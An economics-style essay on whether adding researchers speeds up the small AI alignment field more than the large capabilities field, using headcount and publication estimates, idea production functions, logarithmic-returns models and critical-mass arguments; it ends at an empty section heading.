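# Marginal returns to adding researchers in small and large AI fields

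## The assumption and the size of the two fields

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) divides roughly into two fields. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things more cheaply. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend and behave safely. The capabilities field is many times larger. People who worry about advanced AI often want alignment to keep pace with capabilities, and they reason that this doesn't require as many researchers, because adding one researcher speeds up a small field more than a large one.

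If alignment has 1,000 researchers and capabilities has 50,000, a hundred newly trained researchers who could join either field would enlarge alignment by 10 percent or capabilities by 0.2 percent. If progress follows headcount even loosely, alignment would gain a good deal from them and capabilities hardly anything. But arithmetic alone cannot establish whether progress follows headcount, or whether it does so equally in a small, young field and a large, established one, because that depends on how research works.

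### Where the assumption comes from

Differential technological development means trying to speed up one technology relative to another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival, and Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, reprints the passage and argues with it. Bostrom considered bans weak because a technology with large commercial potential will probably be developed somewhere regardless of the law, and with some technologies a single breach could be fatal. But people can still influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore argued that they should try to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, this meant developing vaccines,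 antiviral drugs and diagnostics early, and delaying biological weapons as long as possible.

Bostrom returned to the principle in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), this time with AI as the main case. The chapter separates state risks, such as an asteroid strike, which build up as long as the world stays in some condition, from step risks, which come with a single transition. On this view, the arrival of machines far more intelligent than people is a step risk. The danger depends on how much protective work people have finished by then, and waiting longer does not by itself make the transition more dangerous. This reasoning underlies the hope that alignment research will "keep pace".

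It is hard to sort technologies into protective and dangerous ones. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting because it could help against other threats such as nanotechnology, but Nielsen suspects that few people would class it that way today. Even a defensive technology like a missile shield can be dangerous, since a country behind it may feel freer to strike first. Alignment research is more clearly protective than most technologies, though some of it also makes AI systems more useful and so advances capabilities.

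Bostrom's principle identifies the field to speed up. It leaves open how much one extra researcher would speed it up, and for that people usually turn to a rule of thumb from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Effective altruists commonly rank problems by scale, tractability and neglectedness, where a problem is neglected if it receives few resources. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice in this tradition, has written the value of one more person as a product of three ratios:

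- the good done by solving one percent more of the problem (scale);
- the percentage of the problem solved when resources rise by one percent (tractability);
- the percentage by which one more person raises the resources (neglectedness).

The neglectedness ratio follows from the headcounts alone. One person adds 0.1 percent to a field of 1,000 and 0.002 percent to a field of 50,000, so alignment starts with a fiftyfold advantage. The tractability ratio has to be estimated from evidence. Inferring a larger speed-up from headcounts alone assumes that tractability is about the same in both fields, or at least that it does not differ by anything close to a factor of fifty. Critics of the neglectedness criterion and formal models of research both give reasons to check this assumption.

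### What "more" can mean

People who say that a hundred new researchers do more in alignment than in capabilities may mean any of three things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

One claim concerns the **proportional speed-up**, the percentage by which the newcomers raise their own field's rate of progress. Suppose, for illustration, that the extra 10 percent of researchers make alignment 5 percent faster and the extra 0.2 percent make capabilities 0.1 percent faster. A funder or government that wants to change the relative pace of the two fields needs these percentages. They also bear on the choice between the two halves of Bostrom's principle. Persuading a hundred capabilities researchers to retire would cut that field's headcount by 0.2 percent, while recruiting a hundred alignment researchers would increase theirs by 10 percent. If the relative pace is changed through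 headcount, accelerating the small field seems to take far fewer people than slowing the large one.

The **absolute gain** is the extra output itself, measured in units that can be compared across fields, such as papers. If every newcomer writes two papers a year, the hundred newcomers add two hundred papers a year whichever field they join, so neither field has an advantage. The small field would gain more if its easy problems were still unsolved, or if people in a crowded field mostly duplicated one another's work. The large field would gain more if colleagues, shared tools and good supervision made each newcomer more productive. The absolute gain is the right measure for a science ministry that wants the most research for the salaries it pays, and for anyone comparing the value of one more alignment result with that of one more capabilities result.

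Another question is **readiness**, or whether the newcomers improve the chance that people know how to align dangerous AI before they build it. A proportional speed-up contributes to this, but its worth depends on how much work remains and how much time is left. If dangerous AI is five years away and the remaining alignment work would take ten years at the present pace, a 5 percent speed-up shortens the work to about nine and a half years, which is still much too late. If the remaining work would take 5.2 years, the same speed-up shortens it to just under five, and the hundred researchers allow it to be finished in time. Somebody deciding between training alignment researchers, lobbying for regulation and paying for computer security therefore can't rely on a large proportional speed-up alone and has to form a view on readiness, which involves a lot of guesswork about dates.

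### Researcher elasticity and returns to scale

The proportional claim depends on the **researcher elasticity**, the percentage rise in a field's speed of progress when its number of researchers rises by one percent and nothing else changes. If the elasticity is 1, 10 percent more researchers bring 10 percent faster progress; if it is 0.5, they bring about 5 percent, and if it is zero, they make no difference. The elasticity can exceed 1 if researchers make one another more productive. For the hundred newcomers to give capabilities as large a percentage boost as alignment, the elasticity in capabilities would have to be about fifty times the elasticity in alignment. The proportional claim looks safe because this margin is so wide. The claim about absolute gain is less secure, because a modest difference in what an extra person produces in each field is enough to determine whether it is true.

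**Returns to scale**, which are often confused with marginal returns, describe what happens to output when all of a field's inputs grow together, including researchers, computers, data and support staff. Returns are constant if doubling every input doubles output, increasing if output more than doubles, and decreasing if it less than doubles. A field can have constant returns to scale and still have a researcher elasticity well below 1, since doubling only the researchers leaves twice as many people sharing the same computers. The distinction matters a great deal in AI, where an experiment can cost more than the salary of the person who runs it.

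### How many people work on alignment

Discussions of the field's size usually start from Stephen McAleese's list of organisations working on AI safety, which covers alignment and some neighbouring work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists 67 active organisations doing technical safety research, with 604 full-time equivalents. (A full-time equivalent is one full-time worker, or several part-timers whose hours add up to one.) A second list, of organisations working on policy, governance and advocacy, adds about 500 full-time equivalents, for a total of roughly 1,100. McAleese's 2022 estimates were 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

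McAleese estimated the number of researchers at each organisation by judgement, after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. The growth rate is less certain than the total. An exponential curve fitted to the technical figures rises by 21 percent a year, but the fitted data give every organisation its present size from the year it was founded. Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers, for example, are counted from 2010 onwards. This inflates the early totals and understates growth. Comparing the 2022 and 2025 totals directly gives 26 percent a year, which probably overstates growth because the later list includes organisations that the earlier one missed. At those rates, the 604 technical researchers in 2025 would grow to roughly 730 to 760 in 2026.

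The larger problem is deciding who counts as a safety researcher. A list of dedicated organisations leaves out university researchers who split their time between alignment methods and ordinary language-model benchmarks. According to a comment in the forum thread *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese suspected early on that safety work in academia was growing faster than the new organisations. The wiki page *Safety Research & Resources* attributes to 80,000 Hours an estimate that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks when academics and staff at the big companies are included. That estimate is second-hand and vague, but conference papers also suggest a larger field.

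The best evidence from papers comes from a 2026 project, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classed 48 papers as AI safety in 2022 (1.0 percent of the total), 744 in 2025 (6.1 percent) and 999 in 2026 (8.3 percent), with that year's NeurIPS still to come. The project then searched the full texts for a safety organisation, training programme or funder behind each paper. It found one for 150 of the 954 safety papers it could retrieve from 2026, compared with five of nine in 2019. Even allowing for the project's estimate that it missed about a tenth of affiliations, more than four in five of the 2026 safety papers came from people with no visible tie to the dedicated safety world, most of whom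 would be absent from a list like McAleese's.

The conference count does not establish that the alignment field is five or six times larger than the list. It leaves out reports, blog posts and preprints, which make up much of the work of dedicated organisations, and it covers a wide category. Across all years, the category includes 657 papers on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained model), 298 on robustness to adversarial inputs and 286 on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults). It has only 34 on scheming and deception and nine on control (trying to keep AI systems safe even if they are misaligned). Someone who considers those last two topics central would conclude from the same data that the field is tiny.

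A broader search found that safety made up a lower share of AI research. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, trained a classifier to find anything "in the ballpark" of AI safety in a corpus of hundreds of millions of articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. Annual output grew by 312 percent over the period, or about 33 percent a year, but safety still made up only about 2 percent of AI research because the rest was growing too.

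ETO's newer figures, for 2019 to 2024, suggest that AI safety's share of AI research is nearer 3 percent. The country table on ETO's *AI safety* page credits American authors with 11,829 articles, or 21 percent of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts nearly 200,000 articles on medical AI at roughly a tenth of all AI research, which implies a total of about two million. Both estimates use rounded percentages, and ETO revised its classification of research fields between the two releases, so the apparent rise from 2 to 3 percent may be partly due to method. Safety output grew at very different rates across countries from 2019 to 2024, by 66 percent in the United States, 365 percent in China and 1,481 percent in India.

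A very broad definition of safety yields a smaller share (2 or 3 percent) than a narrower one (8 percent) because the denominators differ. ETO divides by all AI research, including tumour detection and self-driving cars, whereas the three conferences concentrate on machine learning methods, which is where safety researchers also publish.

### How many people work on capabilities

There is no list like McAleese's for capabilities, and the available totals all include people who do no research. The broadest comes from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which estimated in 2026 that about 519,000 people in the United States develop AI systems. CSET left out workers who only use AI tools, a group that had inflated earlier counts. Its definition still includes everyone who designs, trains, fine-tunes, scales or deploys a system, so it counts an engineer adapting a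 ready-made model for an insurance company as well as someone inventing a new training method. The estimate also excludes people working outside the United States.

At the other extreme, one can count only the leading companies. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to the stock-market filing described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI had about 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. Most of the new hires were to go into product development, engineering, research and sales, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Republic World's *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026*. Both companies were also growing quickly in 2023, when Anthropic went from 85 to 300 people and OpenAI from 375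 to 770, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*.

These totals include lawyers, recruiters and salespeople, as well as the companies' own alignment teams, so they set only an upper limit on the number of capabilities researchers at the two firms. Their growth is also a poor guide to the growth of research, because a company that starts selling a lot of software needs many salespeople. Conference papers are a better guide. Accepted papers not classed as safety rose from 4,950 in 2022 to 11,505 in 2025, or 32 percent a year. CSET's data on job advertisements also point to fast growth, as about a fifth of the 1.6 million postings for AI developers since 2010 date from 2025.

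Alignment is growing more slowly than the larger field when measured by staff at dedicated organisations, at 21 to 26 percent a year against about 32 percent. But it is catching up when measured by conference papers, as the number of safety papers multiplied by about two and a half every year from 2022 to 2025. Both findings can hold if most of the growth comes from university researchers who have taken up safety topics without joining a safety organisation. It is unclear how much of their work an alignment specialist would recognise as alignment. Some of the growth may also come from relabelling, now that the topic is fashionable, although classifying papers by their abstracts offers some protection against authors who merely add the word "safety".

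The hundred newcomers equal six months of normal growth in a field of 1,000 people that grows by 21 percent a year, but less than three days of normal growth in a field of 50,000 that grows by 32 percent a year.

### How the ratio changes with the definition

The two fields differ more in funding than in headcount. Philanthropic funding for AI safety was $110 million to $130 million in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki, a secondary compilation. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic alone spent $3.2 billion on personnel and $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, which at a yearly rate is about two hundred times the philanthropic sum. The comparison is unfair because the years differ, much of Anthropic's computing serves paying customers, and the philanthropic figure leaves out what companies and governments spend on safety. Still, Anthropic spends more than $3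 million a year on computing per employee, and an alignment researcher at a small non-profit has nothing like that. The return on adding a hundred such researchers therefore depends on whether they also get more computers.

| Measure | Alignment or safety | Capabilities, or the rest of AI | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference papers, 2026 | 999 | 10,980 | 11 to 1 | *How much of ML research is about AI safety* |
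| Dedicated technical staff (2025) against all staff of Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) | 604 | about 9,800 | 16 to 1 | McAleese; EconoTimes; Republic World |
| All AI articles, 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | about 1.9 million | 35 to 1 | ETO; ETO |
| All AI articles, 2018–2023 | 2 percent | 98 percent | 49 to 1 | ETO |
| Safety philanthropy (2024) against Anthropic's staff and computing (2026, yearly rate) | about $120 million | about $24 billion | 200 to 1 | Longterm Wiki; EconoTimes |
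| Dedicated technical staff (2025) against US AI developers (2026) | 604 | 519,000 | 860 to 1 | McAleese; CSET |

The ratios run from about 11 to about 860, and much of that range comes from pairing a strict definition of one field with a loose definition of the other. The 860 compares full-time specialists worldwide with every American who puts an AI system into service. Counting instead the "several thousand" people who work on AI risks at least some of the time lowers the ratio to about 170, if that number is 3,000. Inside the companies, the count depends on which jobs are considered safety work. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. That would be a few hundred people, or roughly one for every thirty employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

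Alignment is the smaller field on every one of these measures, usually by a factor of ten or more, so a hundred newcomers always enlarge it by a larger percentage than they would enlarge capabilities. The choice of measure changes how large a difference in researcher elasticity it would take to cancel that advantage. At 11 to 1, capabilities would need an elasticity eleven times that of alignment, which is large but imaginable if newcomers to a young field lack supervisors and computers. At 860 to 1, it is hard to think of any mechanism that would produce a difference that large. For judging how AI methods advance, the low end of the range deserves more weight than it usually gets, because most of CSET's half-million developers apply existing methods rather than look for new ones.

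The worked examples from here on use round numbers of 1,000 alignment researchers and 50,000 capabilities researchers. The alignment figure updates McAleese's technical count to 2026 and allows for some people the list leaves out. The capabilities figure keeps alignment at about the 2 percent share that ETO found.

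## What models of research predict

Economists who study long-run growth link the number of researchers to the speed of progress with an equation called the idea production function. They built it to explain the growth of whole economies and later applied it to single technologies such as computer hardware, crops and medicines. The researcher elasticity is one of its parameters, so the equation shows what a given elasticity implies for a field of 1,000 people and for one of 50,000.

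### The idea production function

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, and Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, both use a form of the equation that goes back to a 1995 paper by Jones. With its terms slightly rearranged, it is:

dA/dt = θ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

- A is the level the field has reached, which for a technology might be the amount of computing that one dollar buys.
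- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- R is the number of researchers.
- λ (lambda) is the researcher elasticity.
- β (beta) is the depletion parameter, which sets how fast further progress gets harder as A rises.
- θ (theta) is a constant that absorbs everything else that makes the field more or less productive.

If λ is 0.5, doubling the researchers makes progress about 41 percent faster, because 2^0.5 is about 1.41. Jones expects duplicated work to push λ below 1, but the equation allows any positive value.

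The exponent 1 − β combines two opposing effects, which Jones described in the earlier *Growth and Ideas*. Past discoveries can make today's researchers more productive, which economists call standing on shoulders. They may also use up the easy ideas, just as each catch from a pond stocked with only a hundred fish makes the next one harder. The first effect is stronger than the second if β is below 1, and weaker if β is above 1. Whenever β is above zero, the percentage growth rate keeps falling if the number of researchers stays constant.

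In a field whose headcount grows steadily, A eventually becomes proportional to R^(λ/β), and the ratio λ/β is the returns parameter r. A lasting 10 percent increase in researchers eventually puts the field about 10r percent ahead of where it would otherwise have been, but does not permanently speed up its growth. Economists have estimated λ, β and r for many technologies, with very uneven success.

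### How long a field takes to reach a target

Nobody has an agreed scale for A in alignment. It is still possible to ask how long the field will take to get from where it is now, A₀, to some fixed target, A₁, such as a dependable way of training systems not to deceive their users. Suppose the number of researchers stays constant. Collecting the terms in A on one side of the equation gives

A^(β−1) dA = θ · R^λ dt

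and adding up both sides from the present until the field reaches its target, after a time T, gives

(A₁^β − A₀^β) / β = θ · R^λ · T

If β is zero, the left side is the natural logarithm of A₁/A₀. The left side depends only on the starting point, the target and β, so the time needed is proportional to R^(−λ).

The depletion parameter affects T, but it cancels when one compares T with and without extra researchers. Adding n people to a field of R multiplies its speed by (1 + n/R)^λ. When n is small relative to R, the proportional gain is about λ·n/R, or λ/R per person.

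The same cancellation happens under any rule in which R^λ multiplies something that depends only on the field's progress so far. Erdil and colleagues point out that it is often unclear whether A should be a measure of efficiency, its logarithm or its exponential. The choice changes β, but because of the cancellation it does not change the percentage of time that extra researchers save.

If two fields have the same elasticity λ, the percentage gain from one more researcher is therefore inversely proportional to the field's size. This holds whether returns to scale are decreasing (λ < 1), constant (λ = 1) or increasing (λ > 1). People sometimes argue for the small field by citing diminishing returns, but its percentage gain is larger even without them, as long as the two elasticities are not too far apart.

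### A hundred newcomers

If λ = 0.5 in both fields, growing alignment from 1,000 to 1,100 researchers speeds it up by 4.9 percent (1.1^0.5 ≈ 1.049), while growing capabilities from 50,000 to 50,100 speeds it up by 0.1 percent. If alignment would otherwise have needed ten years to reach its target and capabilities five years to reach dangerous AI, the hundred researchers added to each field save alignment about 5.6 months and capabilities just under two days. Alignment would still reach its target about four and a half years after capabilities reached dangerous AI.

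Other elasticities change the sizes of the two effects:

| λ in alignment | λ in capabilities | Alignment speed-up | Capabilities speed-up | Saved from alignment's 10 years | Saved from capabilities' 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.9% | 0.10% | 5.6 months | 1.8 days |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.9% | 0.16% | 2.3 months | 2.9 days |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 12.1% | 0.24% | 13 months | 4.4 days |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.19% | 0.20% | 7 days | 3.6 days |

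In the second row capabilities has four times the elasticity of alignment, and alignment still gains about twelve times as much in percentage terms. The last row is close to the break-even point, where the large field's elasticity is fifty times the small field's. (For a batch of a hundred people the exact figure is about 48, because each newcomer to the small field slightly dilutes the next.)

A fiftyfold gap in λ could arise because λ is very high in capabilities or because it is very low in alignment, and the second is far more plausible. If λ is 0.2 in alignment, it would have to be 10 in capabilities, so doubling the number of capabilities researchers would make progress about a thousand times faster, which is unlike anything in the history of research. But if λ is 1 in capabilities, it need only be 0.02 in alignment, so doubling the number of alignment researchers would speed up progress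 by little more than one percent. That could happen if every useful project needed a large computing cluster and all the clusters were already busy, or if nobody had time to supervise beginners. The proportional claim would therefore be easier to refute by showing that extra researchers achieve almost nothing in alignment than by showing that they achieve an extraordinary amount in capabilities.

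The forum post *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* measures tractability by the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve, and argues that this share varies by only two or three orders of magnitude among the problems people bother to analyse. Suppose one doubling would normally solve 10 percent of a problem. For a problem ten times less tractable, solving 10 percent would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, and most problems that can be solved at all are probably easier than that. This measure is not the same as λ. A factor of fifty fits within its range, but the two fields would have to lie far apart in it.

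Both fields are also growing, and a fixed addition matters less as a field grows. When headcount changes over time, a field reaches its target once the running total of R^λ reaches a fixed amount. Suppose alignment starts with 1,000 people, grows by 21 percent a year and would reach its target in ten years. By then it has about 6,700 people, and the hundred newcomers, who equaled 10 percent of the field at the start, equal only 1.5 percent. With λ = 0.5 they save about a month and a half, compared with 5.6 months if headcount stayed constant. In a capabilities field that grows by 32 percent a year and needs five years, the saving falls from nearly two days to about sixteen hours. Alignment still saves more time than capabilities, and it regains some of the lost saving if the newcomers also recruit and train others, so that the field stays 10 percent larger than it would have been.

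### The absolute gain

Under the equation, the absolute gain from one more researcher is λ times the average researcher's output. If λ = 0.5, a newcomer who is as able as everyone else adds only half as much to the field's output as the average researcher produces.

If two fields have the same θ, A, β and λ and differ only in headcount, what a newcomer adds is proportional to R^(λ−1). A newcomer to a field of 1,000 therefore adds 50^(1−λ) times as much as a newcomer to a field of 50,000. That is about seven times as much if λ is 0.5, the same amount if λ is 1, and about one-seventh as much if λ is 1.5. In all three cases, the proportional speed-up per person is fifty times greater in the small field.

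The absolute claim depends on diminishing returns, and someone can accept the proportional claim while rejecting the absolute one. The absolute claim also depends on θ, which better computers and supervision could make higher in the large field than in the small one.

### What sets the elasticity

Duplicated work is the usual reason for expecting λ to be below 1. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call it "stepping on toes". Some duplication is accidental, as when two people independently discover the same improvement to inkjet printing. Some is deliberate, as when companies race to patent a faster chip and only the winner gets anything. In their model, each firm ignores how its own research lowers other firms' productivity, because it takes the average productivity of research as given. Duplication also means that a newcomer's publication list can overstate what they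 add to the field. If a rival group would have published one of the newcomer's three papers a month later anyway, the field has gained little more than two.

Duplication is probably worse in capabilities research, where competing companies have reasons to keep their methods secret. But a small field can also duplicate a lot of work if its researchers all choose the same topic. Far more safety papers are about interpretability than control, so a newcomer who works on control is much less likely to repeat what someone else is doing.

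Returns also depend on the quality of recruits. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that research productivity has fallen partly because the people best suited to research tend to enter first, and the sector draws in less suited people as it expands. Their model, fitted to data on earnings, suggests that the average ability of researchers has fallen substantially. If newcomers are half as productive as the people already there, a hundred of them count as fifty, and an elasticity that would have been 0.6 looks like 0.3. This affects recruitment drives more than the worked example, in which the same hundred people could join either field and what matters is how they compare with each field's existing staff.

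Research also includes steps that extra people can't shorten, such as waiting for a model to finish training or for a result needed to choose the next experiment. Suppose that five of alignment's ten remaining years consist of such steps and the other five of work that people can divide. Ten percent more researchers would shorten the divisible part to about 4.5 years and the total to about 9.5, which corresponds to an elasticity of about one half. Ten times as many researchers would cut the total only to 5.5 years, and adding more after that would hardly help. On this account, the elasticity λ falls as a field grows, because a large field has already shortened the divisible part.

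*The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008), by Benjamin Jones (a different economist from the one behind the production function), accounts for the time it takes to learn a subject. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Researchers respond by studying for longer and specialising more narrowly, which makes them less capable alone and more dependent on teams. Much of this effect belongs in β because it results from past progress rather than the current number of researchers. It also lowers λ if each new researcher spends a growing share of their time coordinating with other specialists. Newcomers to a young field have less to read, so they should reach its frontier sooner, though they may have nobody to teach them.

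Most of these mechanisms, if they affect the two fields differently, would make the elasticity lower in the large one. The main forces in the other direction are shortages of supervisors and computers, which could keep λ in alignment close to zero while they last.

Measuring λ directly is hard. Erdil and colleagues report that in practice researchers often cannot reject the hypothesis that λ is zero, which would mean that headcount explains none of the variation in progress. This mostly reflects the limits of the data. An analyst of chess programs, for instance, could count only the people working on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. When a field is new, the narrow count can grow far faster than the broad one because it starts from a lower base. The analyst may also fail to account for a growing supply of computers or ideas from neighbouring fields.

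The equation is also less reliable when ideas are borrowed from elsewhere. Jones warns against applying it to a single country, because a country like Luxembourg grows partly on ideas invented abroad. A small research field also uses outside ideas. Alignment researchers, for example, use methods that capabilities researchers invented. If most progress in alignment came from such methods, adding alignment researchers would have a smaller effect than λ/R implies.

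### Logarithmic returns

The production function takes λ as given. In a series of posts for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt instead derived diminishing returns from the enormous differences in difficulty between problems.

The series begins with a single problem that somebody will solve once and for all after spending some amount of work, D, and not before. Nobody knows D, even to the nearest factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt proposes treating every order of magnitude between a lower limit x and an upper limit y as equally likely. The chance of success by the time people have spent z units of work is then

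ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

and the chance that one more unit solves the problem is 1/(z · ln(y/x)). Suppose a problem might take anything from 100 to a million researcher-years. Each doubling of the total effort brings a 7.5 percent chance of success, whether it takes the total from 100 to 200 or from 100,000 to 200,000. A single researcher-year is worth a hundred times more when the total stands at 1,000 than when it stands at 100,000.

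These chances are estimated before work begins. People who have already spent z units without success should rule out every difficulty below z, which raises the chance of success for the next unit to 1/(z · ln(y/z)), still with the factor 1/z. The approximation fails where people know more than it assumes. Cotton-Barratt's example is nuclear fusion. Nobody knows how hard it is to achieve, but another hundred dollars today clearly won't be enough.

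For a field with many problems, Cotton-Barratt assumes that their difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, with no strong link between how hard a problem is and how much good its solution does. Suppose a field has ten problems that take about one researcher-year each, ten that take about ten, and ten that take about a hundred. If researchers start with the easiest, the three groups take 10, 100 and 1,000 researcher-years, but each yields about the same benefit. Total benefit therefore rises with the logarithm of total effort, which means that each doubling of effort adds about the same benefit as the one before.

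The result doesn't depend much on how well researchers choose problems. Picking those with the best ratio of benefit to cost gives roughly the same curve. Cotton-Barratt simulated the other extreme, in which researchers know nothing and divide their effort equally among all the problems. The simulation had a hundred problems, each 5 percent harder than the last. One more unit of effort after 1,000 units achieved about a quarter of what it achieved after 200, compared with a fifth under a strictly logarithmic law. Returns fell more slowly because each remaining problem got a larger share of the effort as others were solved. Cotton-Barratt regards this as an artefact, since the number of open questions in real fields usually grows.

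If resources grow exponentially and returns are logarithmic, progress should be linear over time, and Cotton-Barratt finds this pattern in several places. In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that first-rate scientific discoveries accumulate at a steady rate while resources grow exponentially, and he deduced the logarithmic law from this. New drug approvals in the United States have also followed a roughly straight line despite exponentially rising spending. The law also allows estimates of marginal value from such trends. If spending on medical research rises by 3 percent a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3 percent increase in total spending yields about 0.6 months of healthy life.

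The examples are suggestive, but Cotton-Barratt admits that drug approvals may have slowed for other reasons, and many theories would predict a straight line. The derivation also does not hold at the start and end of a field. Early returns may be better than logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors with the total number of contributors and found a logarithmic relation in mature fields and a square-root relation in new ones. Doubling the total multiplies the number of first-rate contributors by about 1.41 under the square-root relation, but adds a constant number under the logarithmic one. The difference favours adding researchers to new fields, if the number of first-rate contributors is a fair measure of progress.

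A related model gives a family of curves. It assumes that the effort people could spend on opportunities that do more than q units of good per unit of effort is proportional to q^(−α). This is a Pareto distribution, with a few superb opportunities and many mediocre ones. If people take the best opportunities first, the value of the next unit of effort falls in proportion to E^(−1/α), where E is the total effort so far. When α is 1, total benefit is logarithmic, as before. When α is 2, there are more middling opportunities for each superb one, and total benefit rises with the square root of effort, so doubling E lowers the value of the next unit by 29 percent instead of half. Log-uniform difficulty seems a more natural model of research breakthroughs, but the Pareto model with a larger α may suit a grant-maker, who can always find more mediocre projects to fund.

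### Past effort and present headcount

In both models, returns diminish with the total effort a field has received since it began. The number of people working in it today affects newcomers differently.

If returns are logarithmic, a field's speed at any moment is proportional to its headcount divided by its past effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles that speed, so the researcher elasticity is 1, and the depletion of problems comes entirely from past effort. A hundred more researchers would speed up alignment by 10 percent and capabilities by 0.2 percent. Real fields will speed up less, because these models leave out duplication and waiting.

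The absolute gain from adding a researcher depends on the field's total past effort. If a field has always grown at a steady rate, that total equals its present size divided by its continuous growth rate. If alignment has always grown by 21 percent a year, its 1,000 researchers imply about 5,200 researcher-years of past effort. If capabilities has always grown by 32 percent a year, its 50,000 researchers imply about 180,000. The ratio of past effort is 34 to 1, compared with 50 to 1 for present size, because the faster-growing field has a shorter history relative to its size. If both fields had equally rich stocks of problems, a newcomer's absolute contribution would be 34 times as large in alignment under logarithmic returns, and about six times as large if benefits rise with the square root of effort.

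The two measures can differ much more than this. If thousands of people worked on a field for decades and then abandoned it, its current headcount makes it look neglected, though its easy problems may be gone. A field that thousands of people joined last year looks crowded even though most of its easy problems remain. Oesterheld (2020) argues that people usually assess neglectedness by what is easiest to measure, and that translating such measures into how much good one more unit of resources would do is difficult because it depends on the diminishing-returns curve.

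### Critical mass

All these models assume that the first efforts in a field are the most productive. The most serious theoretical objection to favouring small fields is that early efforts may achieve little until there are enough of them.

*Concave and convex altruism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists reasons why returns can increase with scale. People can specialise once there are enough of them. Each new user makes a network more valuable to the others. Some projects have a natural size, as one whole lion is more useful to a zoo than half a lion and half a zebra. Others have large fixed costs, like a mine that needs months of digging before it reaches gold. Returns often follow an S-shaped curve, increasing at first and diminishing later. A research field may similarly need journals, training programmes, shared software and a few people who can tell good work from bad before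 newcomers can do much.

On such a curve, putting each unit of effort wherever the next unit does the most good can be a mistake. It may lead to an allocation that no small change would improve, even though a larger change would. A funder with enough resources might do better to choose one project and carry it past the threshold, and several small funders might have to agree on the same project.

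In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, Broi describes two people who each choose between an easy intervention and an ambitious one. If both choose the easy one, they achieve a value of 1. If they split up, the easy one yields 0.6 and the ambitious one nothing. If both choose the ambitious one, they achieve 2. People who assume diminishing returns everywhere and always take the easy gains first will never discover the outcome worth 2. Broi is writing about political and social change, not research, but the same reasoning applies to a field that needs a minimum number of people.

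Critical mass weakens the proportional claim less than the absolute one. Suppose, for illustration, that a field needs 600 people to keep its institutions running, and only the rest produce results. In a field of 1,000, a hundred newcomers raise the number of productive people from 400 to 500, so a 10 percent increase in headcount brings a 25 percent increase in speed, an elasticity of about 2.5. In a field of 50,000 with the same fixed costs, a hundred newcomers increase speed by only 0.2 percent. Increasing returns mean an elasticity above 1, so a small field that has just passed its threshold gains a great deal in percentage terms.

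The proportional claim fails if the small field is still below the threshold. If the threshold were 1,500 researchers, 1,100 would achieve no more than 1,000. Adding researchers would help only if the total reached 1,500, though the extra 100 might lay groundwork for those who joined later.

Nobody knows where such a threshold lies, and Broi concedes that this uncertainty can restore diminishing returns. The formula for a problem of unknown difficulty applies here too. If the threshold is equally likely to fall within any doubling of the field's size between 1,000 and 50,000 researchers, a hundred people who join a field of 1,000 have a 2.4 percent chance of pushing it past the threshold. If the field had already reached 10,000 without crossing, the next hundred would have only a 0.6 percent chance. The expected benefit of adding researchers therefore falls as the field grows, even though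 the actual benefit comes all at once when the field crosses the threshold.

Carl Shulman, who writes on effective altruism and AI, argues in reply to *Concave and convex altruism* that an intervention would need many special properties for its returns to keep increasing, and that uncertainty about its cost already produces diminishing returns in expectation. He accepts that small donors can face increasing returns, because finding out where to give takes as much work for a small gift as for a large one. A student deciding whether to spend a year learning about alignment is in much the same position as a small donor.

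The AI field may also have already made the initial investments a new field needs. *A cause can be too neglected* quotes the philosopher Will MacAskill, who told Robert Wiblin that AI might deserve more people than other problems of similar importance, such as war, because the infrastructure for having an impact on AI already exists and inputs to AI are growing fast. Alignment as a whole seems unlikely to be below critical mass, given how many organisations and conference papers already deal with safety. Control and the study of scheming, which have a few dozen conference papers between them, could be below it, and newcomers to those topics may depend heavily on a handful of people.

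### The dispute over neglectedness

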